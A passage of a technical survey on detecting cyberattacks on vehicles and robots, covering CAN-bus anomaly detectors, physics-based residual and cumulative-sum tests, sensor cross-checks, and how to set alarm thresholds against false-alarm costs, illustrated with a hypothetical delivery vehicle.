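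On the delivery vehicle's bus, a block of 100 messages would normally contain five wheel-speed identifiers. The forged stream would raise that to nine or ten, so the autoencoder might well catch it without measuring time. The reprogrammed controller would leave the identifiers unchanged, so the autoencoder's score would not change, however false the reported speed. A model trained on normal traffic can detect an attack that was absent from its training data, but only if the attack changes something the model measures.

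A next-message predictor can check message payloads. It uses recent messages to predict the values in the next one and bases its score on the residual, the difference between the actual and predicted values. Althunayyan and colleagues describe a 2023 detector in which an LSTM learned the usual sequence of payloads from each controller. Its predictions became much worse during an attack, and a simple statistical classifier raised an alarm when the error increased.

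If the delivery vehicle never brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared, its true speed falls by at most 0.05 metres per second between one wheel-speed message and the next. If the reprogrammed controller reports 6 metres per second immediately after reporting 10, the residual is about 4, or 80 times the largest normal drop. But if the reported speed falls by 0.05 with each message, it reaches 6 in 0.8 seconds, and every step looks like hard but ordinary braking. To detect this, the predictor would also have to read other messages, which show that nobody has applied the brakes and that the motor is turning as fast as before.

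Many predictors and autoencoders can't compare message types with one another, because their designers trained a separate model for each type. This simplifies training, but Althunayyan and colleagues point out that it hides anomalies in the relation between types. NeuroCAN, a 2021 design, gives each model the values from other message types as context, but this requires substantial extra memory and computing.

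Models trained only on normal traffic also tend to score lower than classifiers. Althunayyan and colleagues reviewed papers from before February 2025, in which many classifiers detected more than 99% of attacks, while one LSTM trained only on normal traffic reached 93% accuracy. The comparison favors the classifiers because their tests usually contain the same attacks as their training data. A model trained only on normal traffic is the more realistic starting point for an operator that has no recordings of attacks on its own vehicles.

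### An attack on a military robot

The University of South Australia (2023) announced an algorithm that was "99% successful in preventing a malicious attack" on a replica of a US Army ground robot, with false alarms below 2%. The underlying experiment, reported in Santoso and Finn's *Trusted Operations of a Military Ground Robot*, measured how well a neural network detected an attack, not whether it prevented one. The experiment is three years old, and researchers have since built much smaller detectors, but it involved a real attack on a real machine.

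The robot, a GVR-BOT, is a small tracked vehicle with a top speed of 2 metres per second. It runs the first version of the Robot Operating System (ROS), widely used software in which programs exchange messages through named channels. This version doesn't encrypt the messages or properly check who sends them. The researchers used a man-in-the-middle attack, in which an intruder intercepts and alters the messages between two programs. They replaced the drive commands from the handheld controller with unrelated data from the robot's motion sensor, and the robot stopped responding to its operator.

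A second computer recorded the traffic over Wi-Fi for 10 minutes. It sampled 33 variables every tenth of a second, including battery charge, motor temperatures, track speeds, acceleration and the commanded speed, which gave 6,000 samples. The attack began about halfway through. Santoso and Finn rescaled each variable to lie between −1 and 1 and turned windows of samples into small images, with one row for each variable. They trained a convolutional neural network, which looks for local patterns in images, on half the data and tested it on the rest. The network was a supervised classifier because it learned from labelled examples of normal driving and of the attack.

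With single samples as input, the network flagged every attack sample and 3.6% of the normal ones. Santoso and Finn then required three consecutive decisions to agree, which lowered the false alarm rate to 1.6% and raised accuracy to 99.2%. The university's figures come from this result. On the delivery vehicle, a false alarm rate of 1.6% would mean about 460 false alarms a day at one decision a second, and thousands at the experiment's ten samples a second. Windows of five samples with the same voting rule gave no errors, but three windows take 1.5 seconds to collect, compared with 0.3 seconds for three single samples. At full speed, the delivery vehicle would cover 15 metres in that time instead of 3.

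An older learning method, the support vector machine, also caught every attack sample but flagged 15.5% of the normal ones. Santoso and Finn didn't compare the network with a hand-written rule. During the attack the robot was receiving commands but not following them, so a rule that compared commanded speed with actual speed might have worked as well.

The perfect detection rate also comes from many samples of only one kind of attack on one robot. Training and test data came from the same recordings, so the network was tested on an attack it had been trained on. The attack always came in the second half, when the battery had presumably run down and the motors had been working for longer. Battery charge and motor temperature were among the 33 values, so the network may partly have learned to tell late samples from early ones. The experiment shows that this attack left a clear trace in the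 robot's messages, but not how many other attacks the network would miss or how it would behave on another GVR-BOT with a worn track.

Faults are another difficulty. In *A Data-Driven Cyber-Physical System Using Deep-Learning Convolutional Neural Networks*, a companion study of false data injected into the same robot, Santoso and Finn (2023) found that an attack is harder to distinguish from legitimate operation when the robot is built to keep working after something breaks, because it may behave oddly in both cases. They again report high accuracy from tests on a single type of robot.

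### Combining rules and models in stages

On a bus with 2,000 messages a second, a detector that examines every message has half a millisecond for each. Rules that need little computation can save time by handling the obvious cases. On the delivery vehicle, a counter for each message type would catch the forged wheel-speed stream, and a list of permitted identifiers would catch most random messages. A learned model could then be used mainly to check payloads.

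Althunayyan and colleagues describe two older designs that mix rules and learning. A 2021 detector looked up incoming data in a Bloom filter, a compact table that can quickly rule out items it doesn't contain, then passed the data to an LSTM. A 2022 detector called CAN-CID combined fixed limits on message timing with a small neural network that read identifier sequences. It raised an alarm when anomalies made up too large a share of the traffic in a short period.

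More recent designs often combine two learned models. *FAST-IDS* (Devika S, Hari and colleagues, 2025) puts an anomaly detector before a classifier. The design is for the radio messages that vehicles use to tell each other their position, speed, acceleration and heading, rather than for CAN. An attacker could use such messages to report a car that isn't there. The data came from a traffic simulation with 19 types of attack.

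The anomaly detector reconstructs each message, much as an autoencoder does. Its score is the average of the reconstruction's mean squared error and the reconstruction's distance from typical data, with the distance adjusted for how the values normally vary together. Messages it flags go to the classifier, which examines windows of 20 samples and identifies the type of attack.

Devika S and colleagues report a recall of 92.79% for the anomaly detector, which is the average of its results on normal and attack data. The detector correctly passed 99.67% of normal data but flagged only 85.9% of attack data. The classifier never receives the 14.1% of attack data that the detector missed, so it can't correct those errors.

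The method may not be able to achieve even those two figures together. As published, it counts a score as anomalous if it lies outside the middle half of the scores for normal data, but as normal if it lies within a range four times as wide, so some scores count as both. If each figure was calculated with its own range, no single setting would achieve both, and the narrow range alone would flag about half of all normal traffic.

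The classifier's accuracy was 97.88%, but its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of attacks caught, was only 78%. The gap probably arises because accuracy was calculated as if each attack type were a separate yes-or-no question. With 19 types, a classifier that names the wrong one a fifth of the time still gets about 98% of those answers right. The tested classifier recognised some types every time and one only 43% of the time.

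Devika S and colleagues also trained a version of the classifier without ten of the attack types and tested whether it would mark them as unknown. It marked 85% of the samples as unknown on average, ranging from 50% to 100% by type. However, they chose its threshold by comparing results on known and unknown attacks. The attacks left out of training therefore still influenced the design, which was not the case for Khandelwal and Shreejith's autoencoder.

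Designers can also reverse the order. In a 2024 detector by Althunayyan and colleagues, a classifier first checks for known attacks, and an autoencoder then examines everything the classifier labels harmless. This gives the detector a second chance to catch attacks that were not in the classifier's training data. The detector's F1 score was above 99% for known attacks and about 95% for unknown ones.

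Khandelwal and Shreejith run their two models side by side and raise an alarm if either one detects an attack. The alarm includes the attack's name if the classifier detects it. If only the autoencoder does, the guard reports an unclassified anomaly. An attack therefore has to get past both models, but the false alarms of both add up. Khandelwal and Shreejith acknowledge that a new attack that changes only payloads may still get past both, because the autoencoder ignores payloads and the classifier can identify only the attacks in its training data. The reprogrammed wheel-speed controller could carry out such an attack. Catching it might require a separate model of how the vehicle moves.

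### Delay, memory and power

Staged detectors vary widely in the computing resources they need. The table also includes MTH-IDS, a 2022 design covered by Althunayyan and colleagues. It uses decision trees to detect known attacks and clustering to detect unknown ones. The figures come from different hardware, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Detector | Input | Processing delay | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
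| Classifier (Khandelwal and Shreejith) | One CAN message | 0.25 ms per message | About 6,200 parameters |
| Autoencoder (Khandelwal and Shreejith) | 100 CAN identifiers | 0.42 ms per block | 47,425 parameters |
| MTH-IDS (Althunayyan and colleagues) | Identifier and 3 payload bytes | 0.6 ms | 2.61 MB |
| Classifier, then autoencoder (Althunayyan and colleagues) | CAN identifiers and payloads | Not given | 2.98 MB, 253,582 parameters |
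| FAST-IDS (Devika S and colleagues) | Radio messages between vehicles | 195 ms per vehicle | 3,353 MiB of memory in use |

MTH-IDS is small partly because it reads only three of the eight payload bytes. It would miss an attack that changed the other five without changing the identifiers.

Most of the autoencoder's delay comes from collecting messages rather than processing them. At 2,000 messages a second, a block of 100 takes 50 milliseconds to arrive. Khandelwal and Shreejith tried blocks of 10 and 50, but the model learned less from them, and larger blocks would have taken longer to fill.

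FAST-IDS is much heavier, even after compression. Its designers removed the 40% of filters with the smallest weights from its convolutional layers, retrained the network and stored the remaining weights with less precision. This made the model 77.2% smaller and halved its running time, but reduced its performance by about 5%. On a Jetson Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices, it took 102.6 seconds to process data from 526 vehicles, or 0.195 seconds for each. (The paper's conclusion misprints this as 0.195 milliseconds.) With a spare Jetson Nano, the delivery vehicle could check about five of its neighbours every second.

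Power use matters too, especially on a drone. Khandelwal and Shreejith's classifier uses 0.8 millijoules per message, or 1.6 watts at 2,000 messages a second. *SecCAN* (2025) describes a learned detector built into the CAN controller, the circuit that receives messages from the bus. This detector uses 73.7 microjoules per message, or about 0.15 watts at the same rate, and takes up less than 30% of the main logic elements on the same model of chip as the classifier. It also classifies each message before the message has fully arrived, so it could in principle block a message before any software acts on it. Both detectors run on a chip with reconfigurable circuits, which many ordinary vehicle controllers lack.

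In Liu and colleagues' design, a small model on the vehicle makes the first decision, and a large language model in the cloud rechecks cases where the small model's confidence is low. To protect privacy, the vehicle uploads altered copies of the messages. If the reply arrives too late, the vehicle uses the small model's answer, so a jammed link would remove the cloud check without stopping detection. On the low-confidence cases, the cloud model's accuracy was 39 to 42 percentage points higher than the small model's.

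The small model also learns from the cloud model's answers, which raised its average F1 score across attack types by up to 25% (relative). Because the small model can be wrong even when its confidence is high, the vehicle also uploads a small random sample of the high-confidence cases. The reprogrammed wheel-speed controller might well be among the high-confidence cases, but a small sample could take a while to include it.

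## Checking sensor readings against the laws of motion

The reprogrammed wheel-speed controller gets past most detectors that learn from message traffic, because only the value in its messages is false. But a heavy vehicle can change speed only as fast as its motor, brakes and tyres allow, so a guard can calculate roughly what the wheel-speed sensor should read now from the vehicle's speed a second ago and the driving computer's commands since then. A large or lasting disagreement means that a sensor is wrong, a command did not take effect, or something the calculation leaves out has affected the vehicle.

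### From a prediction to an alarm

The calculation starts from the machine's state, the few numbers that describe its motion at one moment, such as speed and heading. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, give the usual form, here without its noise terms:

x_(k+1) = A x_k + B u_k

ŷ_k = C x_k

In these equations, x_k is the state at step k, u_k is the set of commands given at that step, and ŷ_k is the set of predicted sensor readings. A, B and C are matrices of fixed numbers. A describes how the state changes on its own, B describes how the commands change it, and C describes how the sensors measure it. The residual is the actual reading minus the predicted one, r_k = y_k − ŷ_k.

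The delivery vehicle's speed is read once a second, so predicting the next reading takes only simple arithmetic. If the vehicle is moving at 8 m/s and the driving computer commands braking at 1 m/s², the next reading should be 7 m/s. If the sensor reports 7.1 m/s, the residual is 0.1 m/s. Bumps, slopes and sensor noise might routinely produce residuals of that size.

The simplest test raises an alarm whenever a single residual exceeds a limit. Urbina and colleagues reviewed several dozen earlier papers and found that most used this test. It has no memory, so an attacker can stay just under the limit indefinitely. The cumulative-sum test adds a memory:

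S_k = max(0, S_(k−1) + |r_k| − b)

The sum S starts at zero. For each reading, the detector adds the size of the residual to S and subtracts a fixed allowance, b. S cannot fall below zero, so an hour of accurate readings does not offset the residuals from a later attack. When S exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and resets S to zero. Engineers set b above the average harmless residual so that S keeps falling back toward zero in normal driving.

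Suppose a detector compares the reported speed with the expected speed once a second, subtracts b = 0.2 m/s from the difference, and adds the result to a running sum. It raises an alarm when the sum exceeds 2 m/s. If an intruder makes the wheel-speed controller report 1.0 m/s too little, the sum rises to 0.8, 1.6 and then 2.4 m/s, so the third reading triggers an alarm. By then, a vehicle that works out its position from speed alone is wrong by 3 m. If the intruder takes off only 0.3 m/s, the sum grows by 0.1 m/s at each reading, and the alarm comes at the 21st, when the position is wrong by 6.3 m. At 0.2 m/s, the sum stays at zero and no alarm ever comes, though the position is wrong by 12 m after 60 seconds.

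### What an undetected attacker can still do

An attacker who knows the settings can do slightly better than 12 m. Call the threshold T. Each reading changes S by at least |r_k| − b, so after n readings S is at least the total of the residuals minus n × b. If there has been no alarm, S is at most T, and therefore:

|r_1| + |r_2| + … + |r_n| ≤ T + n × b

Over 60 one-second readings, the residuals can add up to at most 2 + 60 × 0.2 = 14 m/s, which gives a position error of 14 m. The attacker can use up the threshold only once, for 2 m, and can otherwise add at most 0.2 m a second. A test of single readings with a limit just above 1 m/s would allow an error of 60 m in the same minute.

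A residual test therefore limits the harm an undetected attacker can do but does not eliminate it. Engineers can lower this limit by reducing T or b. But if b falls below the average residual in normal driving, the sum climbs even without an attack and the detector raises false alarms. How far they can reduce T and b depends on how accurately the model predicts.

The 14 m limit also assumes that false readings do not affect the predictions. If the guard starts each prediction from the last reported speed, the intruder can shift the reported speed by another 0.2 m/s every second. After 20 seconds the reported speed is wrong by 4 m/s and the position by 42 m, without an alarm. The guard could instead run the model forward from its own earlier predictions, but then the model's small errors accumulate until the prediction is useless. A common compromise is the Kalman filter, which takes a weighted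 average of the prediction and the reading and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain. If the reading gets a quarter of the weight, a quarter of each false step enters the next prediction.

### A measure for comparing detectors

Urbina and colleagues used this kind of limit to compare detectors, after finding that detection rates could mislead. In a room-sized water treatment plant, they falsified the readings of an acidity sensor and took over the pump that doses acid. A simple linear model with a cumulative sum test caught every attack, but they had not designed the attacks to evade it. An attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold can choose readings that stay just below the threshold, so every detector has a detection rate of zero against that attacker.

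Their measure instead plots the largest deviation that an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time against the average time between false alarms. Each threshold gives one point on the plot. The better of two detectors allows less deviation for the same time between false alarms.

This measure revealed differences between the models that the detection rate had not. Water more acidic than pH 5 damages the plant's membranes. An undetected attacker could make the water that acidic in under 3 minutes against a linear model, but needed over 5 minutes against the most detailed non-linear model.

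In another stage of the plant, the attacker under-reported the level of a tank to make it overflow. When the detector tested single readings, preventing large undetected spills required a limit so tight that false alarms were frequent. With the cumulative sum, a threshold that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes prevented a spill in attacks averaging 40 minutes. At that rate, the delivery vehicle would have about three false alarms in a working day. The recording without attacks lasted only eight hours, so the 170-minute figure is based on about three alarms.

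Two results from simulations of a power grid also matter for vehicles. Models that used both commands and past readings did about ten times better than models that used past readings alone. Attacks on actuators, the devices that carry out commands, were harder to hide than attacks on sensors, because an attacker can choose a false reading exactly but can only partly predict how a physical system will respond to a false command.

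For the delivery vehicle, the measure would be metres of undetected position error per minute against hours between false alarms. Published tests of vehicle detectors tend to report detection rates and delays instead, so the comparisons below are rougher than they could be.

### Textbook equations fitted to one vehicle

Engineers who know how a type of vehicle moves can write down most of the model without learning it from data. *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2018) starts from textbook equations for ground rovers and for drones with four or six rotors. In the equations for a four-rotor drone, acceleration depends on rotor thrust, gravity and air resistance, and the drone tilts when opposite rotors turn at different speeds. Another equation approximates the controller, which corrects the drone based on its current error, the accumulated error and how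 fast the error is changing.

All drones of one type share these equations, but the coefficients differ with weight, shape and controller settings. Choi and colleagues therefore recorded test missions and used standard software to find the coefficients that fitted best. On one drone, the accuracy levelled off after about five flights. They call the fitted equations control invariants because the equations describe a relation between commands and motion that should always hold. They inserted the check into each vehicle's control program, where it added less than 2.3% to the running time.

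Their test is related to the cumulative sum. It averages the squared residuals over a short window, raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold, and resets when the window ends. The team based the window length on the longest lag between model and vehicle in the test missions, and the threshold on the largest error. For the roll angle of an IRIS+ drone, this gave a window of 2.6 seconds and a threshold of 91. A constant difference of 9 degrees between predicted and reported roll would never trigger an alarm, because its square, 81, is below the threshold.

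Choi and colleagues tested 11 combinations of vehicle and control software, with four real vehicles and the rest simulated. The detector raised no false alarms in 20 new missions for each combination and caught every attack, after 0.2 seconds on average. In six detailed trials on a real drone and a real rover, it took 0.6 seconds to detect false satellite positions and 1.1 seconds to detect a corrupted control setting, whose effects took time to build up. At full speed, the delivery vehicle would cover 6 m in 0.6 seconds.

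These figures are impressive, but the test conditions were favourable. The team simulated the attacks with code inside the control program, and some were large, such as one that made a rover report that it was heading 30 degrees off its course. The team also assumed that the attacker knew at most two of three things: the vehicle's physical properties, its controller settings and its current commands. An intruder in the delivery vehicle's driving computer could know all three. Twenty missions per set-up are also too few to rule out occasional false alarms.

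The check is also weak because it restarts at the end of each window, when the model takes the vehicle's reported state as its new starting point. Predictions within a window are independent of the readings, but a drift slow enough to pass in one window should carry over to the next. Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2019), in *Out of Control*, confirmed that detectors using control models can miss stealthy attacks. Their attacks went undetected in simulators and on a real drone and rover, and could make a vehicle crash or stray far from its target.

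One fix is to track deviations over a longer period. The dissertation *Securing Autonomous Vehicles with Robust Physical Invariants* describes SAVIOR, a detector that combines a non-linear motion model with a Kalman filter and a cumulative sum, and reports that it can detect small deviations injected over time. It presumably still misses deviations that stay within its allowance, as any such test must.

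### Learning what the equations leave out

Equations of motion are least accurate when the motion changes abruptly. The extended Kalman filter, used for non-linear systems, treats each short step as a straight line, so its errors grow in sharp turns and stop-and-go driving, both of which are common for delivery vehicles. *AVMON* (Abdo, Malek and colleagues, 2024) points out that a less accurate model needs looser thresholds to avoid false alarms, which lets an attacker alter readings more without being detected.

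AVMON keeps the equations and adds learning in two places. Before the vehicle goes into service, a search program tunes the filter's settings, including how much weight it gives the model and the sensors, until the predictions match recorded driving. Then a small neural network learns to predict the residual. If the filter always overestimates speed by 0.3 m/s in a tight bend, the network can learn to predict that error, and the detector can correct the filter's prediction before comparing it with the reading. A third component is meant to reduce false alarms by distinguishing real changes in motion from momentary disturbances.

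If better predictions allowed the delivery vehicle's engineers to halve b to 0.1 m/s, the largest deviation an undetected attacker could cause in a minute would fall from 14 m to 8 m. But AVMON's network takes sensor readings as its input, so a falsified reading may also change the error the network predicts.

Abdo and colleagues tested AVMON on a remote-controlled car and on a drone set-up that connected real control hardware to a simulator. They report that it was more accurate than two earlier detectors, SAVIOR and PID-Piper, and detected attacks sooner. They also found attacks that got past earlier defences, including some that crashed a drone before the detector detected them.

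The Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Model, from a group at the University of Arizona, gives learning a larger role. *GPS-IDS* (Abrar, Yousseef and colleagues, 2024) describes it in full. The behavior model starts from the bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels, front and rear, as a single wheel and relates steering to turning. A vehicle with 2.5 m between its axles, moving at 5 m/s with its front wheels turned 6 degrees, should turn about 12 degrees a second. If the satellite positions show it going straight, something is wrong.

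The researchers use the model to choose 14 quantities that should be related, including steering angle, rate of turn, satellite position and distance from the planned path. Instead of testing the residual directly, they train a classifier on normal driving and attacks. It gives each sample a score between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm when the score is above the threshold. The researchers call this anomaly detection, although the classifier learns from labelled attacks.

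Abrar and colleagues tested this approach on a rover a tenth the size of a truck, transmitting false satellite signals over a range of less than 3 m. They recorded 180 normal rounds and 65 rounds with an attack. The best classifier reached an F1 score of 94.4% and detected attacks 56.5% faster than the rover's existing Kalman-filter check. That failsafe was a weak baseline because it triggered only after two sensors had looked unreliable for a full second. The classifier's 14 inputs also included the number of satellites in view and the signal quality, so it may have recognised some attacks from the radio signal rather than from the rover's motion.

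Results from 2024 are already old for a learned detector, and a more recent publication is less encouraging. Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, report using a laser to blind the depth camera of a small self-driving car, the QCar. The experiment may be older than the publication, since *An Anomaly Behavior Analysis Framework for Securing Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2023) described a similar test. The best of seven classifiers was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. When it was tested on each fifth of the data in turn, 80.1% of its alarms were correct and it caught 89.4% of the attack samples. Since the data had nearly equal numbers of normal and attack samples, this implies that about 22% of normal samples set off false alarms. At that rate, the delivery vehicle would have a false alarm about every five seconds.

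Tsai and colleagues also report a false alarm rate of 3.98% with no misses, but only for one fifth of the data. In that fifth, 22% of the samples were normal, compared with half in the whole set, and the team used the same samples to choose the threshold. The results from the whole set are more reliable. They probably arise because blinding a camera changes a car's motion only when the car then fails to brake for an obstacle.

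| Detector | Model | Vehicles tested | Detection delay | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control invariants (Choi and colleagues) | Textbook equations with fitted coefficients | 4 real vehicles, others simulated | 0.2 s on average | No false alarms in 20 missions per set-up, no misses |
| AVMON (Abdo and colleagues) | Tuned filter plus a network that predicts its errors | Remote-controlled car, drone hardware with simulated flight | Shorter than SAVIOR and PID-Piper | Fewer than SAVIOR and PID-Piper |
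| Behavior Model, false satellite signals (Abrar and colleagues) | Bicycle model plus classifier | Small rover | 56.5% shorter than the rover's failsafe | F1 score up to 94.4% |
| Behavior Model, blinded camera (Tsai and colleagues) | Bicycle model plus classifier | QCar | Not given | About 22% false alarms, 11% misses |

The 2026 chapter gives a detection time of 0.03 seconds, but this is for a separate check that compares the digital fingerprints of the car's software files with trusted copies. It does not report how fast the motion model works.

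The hand-derived model has better results in the table, but the attacks were too different for a ranking. A model with fitted equations would be more practical for the delivery vehicle's operator, who would need only a few recorded drives and no examples of attacks. A learned correction like AVMON's would be worth adding if errors in bends and at stops forced the engineers to choose a large b.

### Load, wear and wind

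A model fitted to one vehicle may not suit another. Choi and colleagues found substantial errors when they used a model from a four-rotor drone to predict the motion of a six-rotor one, and again when they kept the drone but changed its control software. A heavy load also changes how a vehicle moves, so a model fitted without the load may not suit the loaded vehicle.

Suppose the delivery vehicle weighs 600 kg empty and 1,000 kg fully loaded, and the guard's model uses the empty weight. A motor command that would add 1 m/s every second to the empty vehicle adds only 0.6 m/s to the full one. If each prediction starts from the last reading, the residual is 0.4 m/s, and the cumulative sum passes 2 m/s at the 11th reading. A fully loaded vehicle would therefore set off a false alarm as it pulled away from the depot. The engineers could raise b to 0.4 m/s, but this would double what an attacker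 can add unnoticed at each reading. Choi and colleagues suggest preparing a separate model for each expected load, which would work well here if the depot weighs the parcels.

Wear is slower and harder to measure. A tyre with a radius of 300 mm that has lost 6 mm of tread turns about 2% faster at the same road speed, so at 10 m/s the wheel sensor reads 0.2 m/s too high. If the guard compares this reading with the speed from the satellite receiver, the worn tyre alone produces the largest difference the guard allows. Worn tyres also grip differently in bends, but the bicycle model uses fixed values for grip and mass.

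Wind has a similar effect, especially on drones. Choi and colleagues had a four-rotor drone make a sharp turn at different wind speeds. The error stayed small up to 25 m/s (storm force) but rose sharply at 30 m/s. Movement can also cause false alarms. In a survey of drone security, *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems*, Khanfor, Hamadi and colleagues (2026) recommend more cautious thresholds for drones on patrol than for stationary ones, which are better able to compare all their sensors.

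### Sensors that do not share a weakness

At a large working water utility in the United States, Urbina and colleagues found pairs of signals that rose and fell almost perfectly together. When they trained one model on both signals in a pair, an undetected attacker could cause less deviation than when each signal had its own model, provided that the attacker could falsify only one of the two.

The gain could be much larger on the delivery vehicle, because a speed check limits only how fast the position error grows, and a position check would limit the total error. Suppose the laser scanner finds the vehicle's position by matching nearby walls and kerbs to a map, and the guard raises an alarm if that position differs by more than 2 m from the one calculated from speed. The intruder who subtracts 0.2 m/s from the speed reading would trigger the alarm after little more than 10 seconds. With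 only the speed check, the error would keep growing by 12 m every minute.

Acceleration sensors also help, but only over short periods. The guard has to add up their readings twice to get a position, so a constant error of 0.01 m/s² produces a position error of 0.5 m after 10 seconds and 18 m after a minute. The sensors are therefore better suited to catching a sudden jump in reported position than a slow drift.

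Extra sensors of the same type offer less protection because, as Tsai and colleagues note, they help against random faults but not against an attacker who has prepared for that sensor. The Secure Sentinel's three satellite receivers had this weakness. The laser scanner and the wheel sensors work on different principles, so an attacker would have to deceive both consistently and at the same time.

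Comparing sensors also depends on knowing when each reading was taken. At 10 m/s, a 0.1-second delay in one sensor shifts the position it reports by a metre relative to the others. The Virginia Tech dissertation *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) found that delays too small to notice can disrupt perception systems that combine several sensors. It proposes Aion, a lightweight check of whether events in the different data streams line up in time.

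The comparison cannot detect an intruder who controls all of its inputs. Urbina and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can report exactly what the model predicts while moving the machine somewhere else. If all the delivery vehicle's readings reach the guard through the driving computer, breaking into that computer could be enough to deceive the guard. At least one sensor therefore needs its own connection to the guard.

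## Setting the alarm threshold

Most of the detectors described so far raise an alarm when a score, such as a reconstruction error or a running sum of residuals, crosses a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms. Engineers often show this tradeoff with an ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots the share of attacks caught against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. The curve runs from a threshold so high that the detector never raises an alarm to one so low that it always does. A better detector catches more attacks at the same false alarm rate, but someone still has to choose which point on the curve to use.

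### High accuracy and missed attacks

Accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, is a poor guide when attacks are rare. In 1,000 working days, the delivery vehicle's guard makes 28.8 million decisions. If it makes ten of them during an attack, a guard that never raises an alarm is 99.99997% accurate.

The same problem appears in tests on real traffic. Hossain and Moriano (2026), in *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, compared five classifiers on messages recorded from a car. Of the test messages, 96.8% were harmless. A decision tree, which sorts messages through a series of yes-or-no questions, raised 941 false alarms and missed 1,668 of the 14,899 attack messages. A deep neural network raised 384 false alarms but missed 3,781 attack messages, about a quarter of them. Both were more than 99% accurate. On the recordings with forged engine temperatures, the network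 was 99.8% accurate even though it missed all 88 attack messages.

Hossain and Moriano therefore also report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines both kinds of error. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for guessing, and the network scored 0 on the forged temperatures. *When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks* reviews published detectors for office networks and similarly finds that accuracy above 95% is common but rarely determines whether a detector is fit for use.

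### The base-rate argument

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, asked how likely it is that an alarm indicates a real attack. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(attack | alarm) = P(attack) × P(alarm | attack) / [P(attack) × P(alarm | attack) + P(no attack) × P(alarm | no attack)]

The vertical bar means "given". P(alarm | attack) is the share of attacks caught, and P(alarm | no attack) is the false alarm rate. P(attack) is the base rate, the share of all observations that belong to an attack. People tend to ignore the base rate when they judge such probabilities intuitively.

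Axelsson imagined a small office network that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so that 1 record in 50,000 is part of an intrusion. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Catching only 70% of intrusions at the same false alarm rate would lower that share to 58%, so the false alarm rate matters much more than the miss rate. Axelsson inferred from studies of power stations and other plants that most operators would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false.

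Many detectors of that period had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. Khandelwal and Shreejith's classifier comes close to Axelsson's requirement, but it makes thousands of decisions a second.

Attacks on the delivery vehicle are probably rarer than attacks in Axelsson's office. Suppose one working day in 1,000 contains an attack that lasts ten decisions, and the guard raises an alarm on 99% of those decisions. With a false alarm rate of 2%, the upper limit that the University of South Australia gave for its military robot, the guard would raise 576 false alarms a day. At 0.1%, it would raise about 29 a day, or about 28,800 over the 1,000 days. It would raise an average of 9.9 real alarms in the same period, so about one alarm in 2,900 would be real.

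To have only one false alarm in a month of 30 working days, the guard would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 864,000. Even at that rate, it would raise about 33 false alarms for every attack.

The attack frequency here is a guess, as it was in Axelsson's example. If attacks were ten times as common, about one alarm in 290 would be real at the 0.1% false alarm rate, still too few for an operator to take each alarm seriously. The calculation also assumes the false alarm rate is the same in all conditions.

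### Several alarms in a row

The guard can wait for several consecutive alarms before it reacts. If false alarms are independent, meaning that one does not make the next more likely, the chance of two in a row is the square of the false alarm rate, and the chance of three is the cube. For the delivery vehicle this gives:

| False alarm rate per decision | React to one alarm | React to two in a row | React to three in a row |
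|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 576 false reactions a day | 11 a day | One every 4 days |
| 0.1% | 29 a day | One every 35 days | One every 95 years |

Each extra alarm required before the machine reacts delays the reaction by a second, during which the machine travels 10 metres at full speed. Requiring consecutive alarms also makes faint attacks easier to miss. If the detector raises an alarm in only half of its decisions during a ten-second attack, the chance of at least one alarm is 99.9%, but the chance of three in a row is 51%.

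The 95-year figure assumes that false alarms are independent, which is unrealistic because a wet road or a loose connector can disturb readings for many seconds. Suppose the average rate is still 0.1%, but each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The false alarms then come in about 2.9 bursts a day, lasting ten seconds on average. Requiring three in a row removes only the shortest bursts and leaves 2.3 a day.

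Santoso and Finn's robot experiment suggests that real errors cluster. Requiring three decisions to agree cut the false alarm rate by only about half, but if the errors had been independent, the rate would have fallen by a factor of nearly 800.

### What a miss and a needless stop cost

No false alarm rate is right for every machine, because the best threshold depends on what each error costs. Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, add the two costs together:

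Loss = C × FP(η) × T + damage from the start of the attack until detection

Raising the alarm threshold η reduces the loss from false alarms but increases the loss from late detection. The loss from false alarms is FP(η) × T × C, where FP(η) is the false alarm rate at that threshold, T is the number of decisions and C is the loss from one false alarm. Engineers calculate the total loss for each threshold and choose the one with the lowest total.

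Suppose each needless stop costs the delivery vehicle's operator $20, and an attack does $10,000 of damage every second until the vehicle stops. Suppose also that the detector flags every second of an attack, and that a burst of false alarms causes only one stop. The table gives the total loss over 1,000 days with one ten-second attack, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

| Rule | Independent false alarms | False alarms in bursts |
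|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first alarm | $586,000 | $67,600 |
| Stop after two in a row | $20,600 | $71,800 |
| Stop after three in a row | $30,000 | $76,700 |

If false alarms are independent, the vehicle should stop at the second alarm. Stopping at the first would cost more than having no guard, since the attack could do only $100,000 of damage, and waiting for a third would add more in damage than it saves in stops. If false alarms come in bursts, the vehicle should stop at the first alarm, because waiting saves less in stops than it adds in damage. Engineers therefore need to know how false alarms cluster as well as how often they occur.

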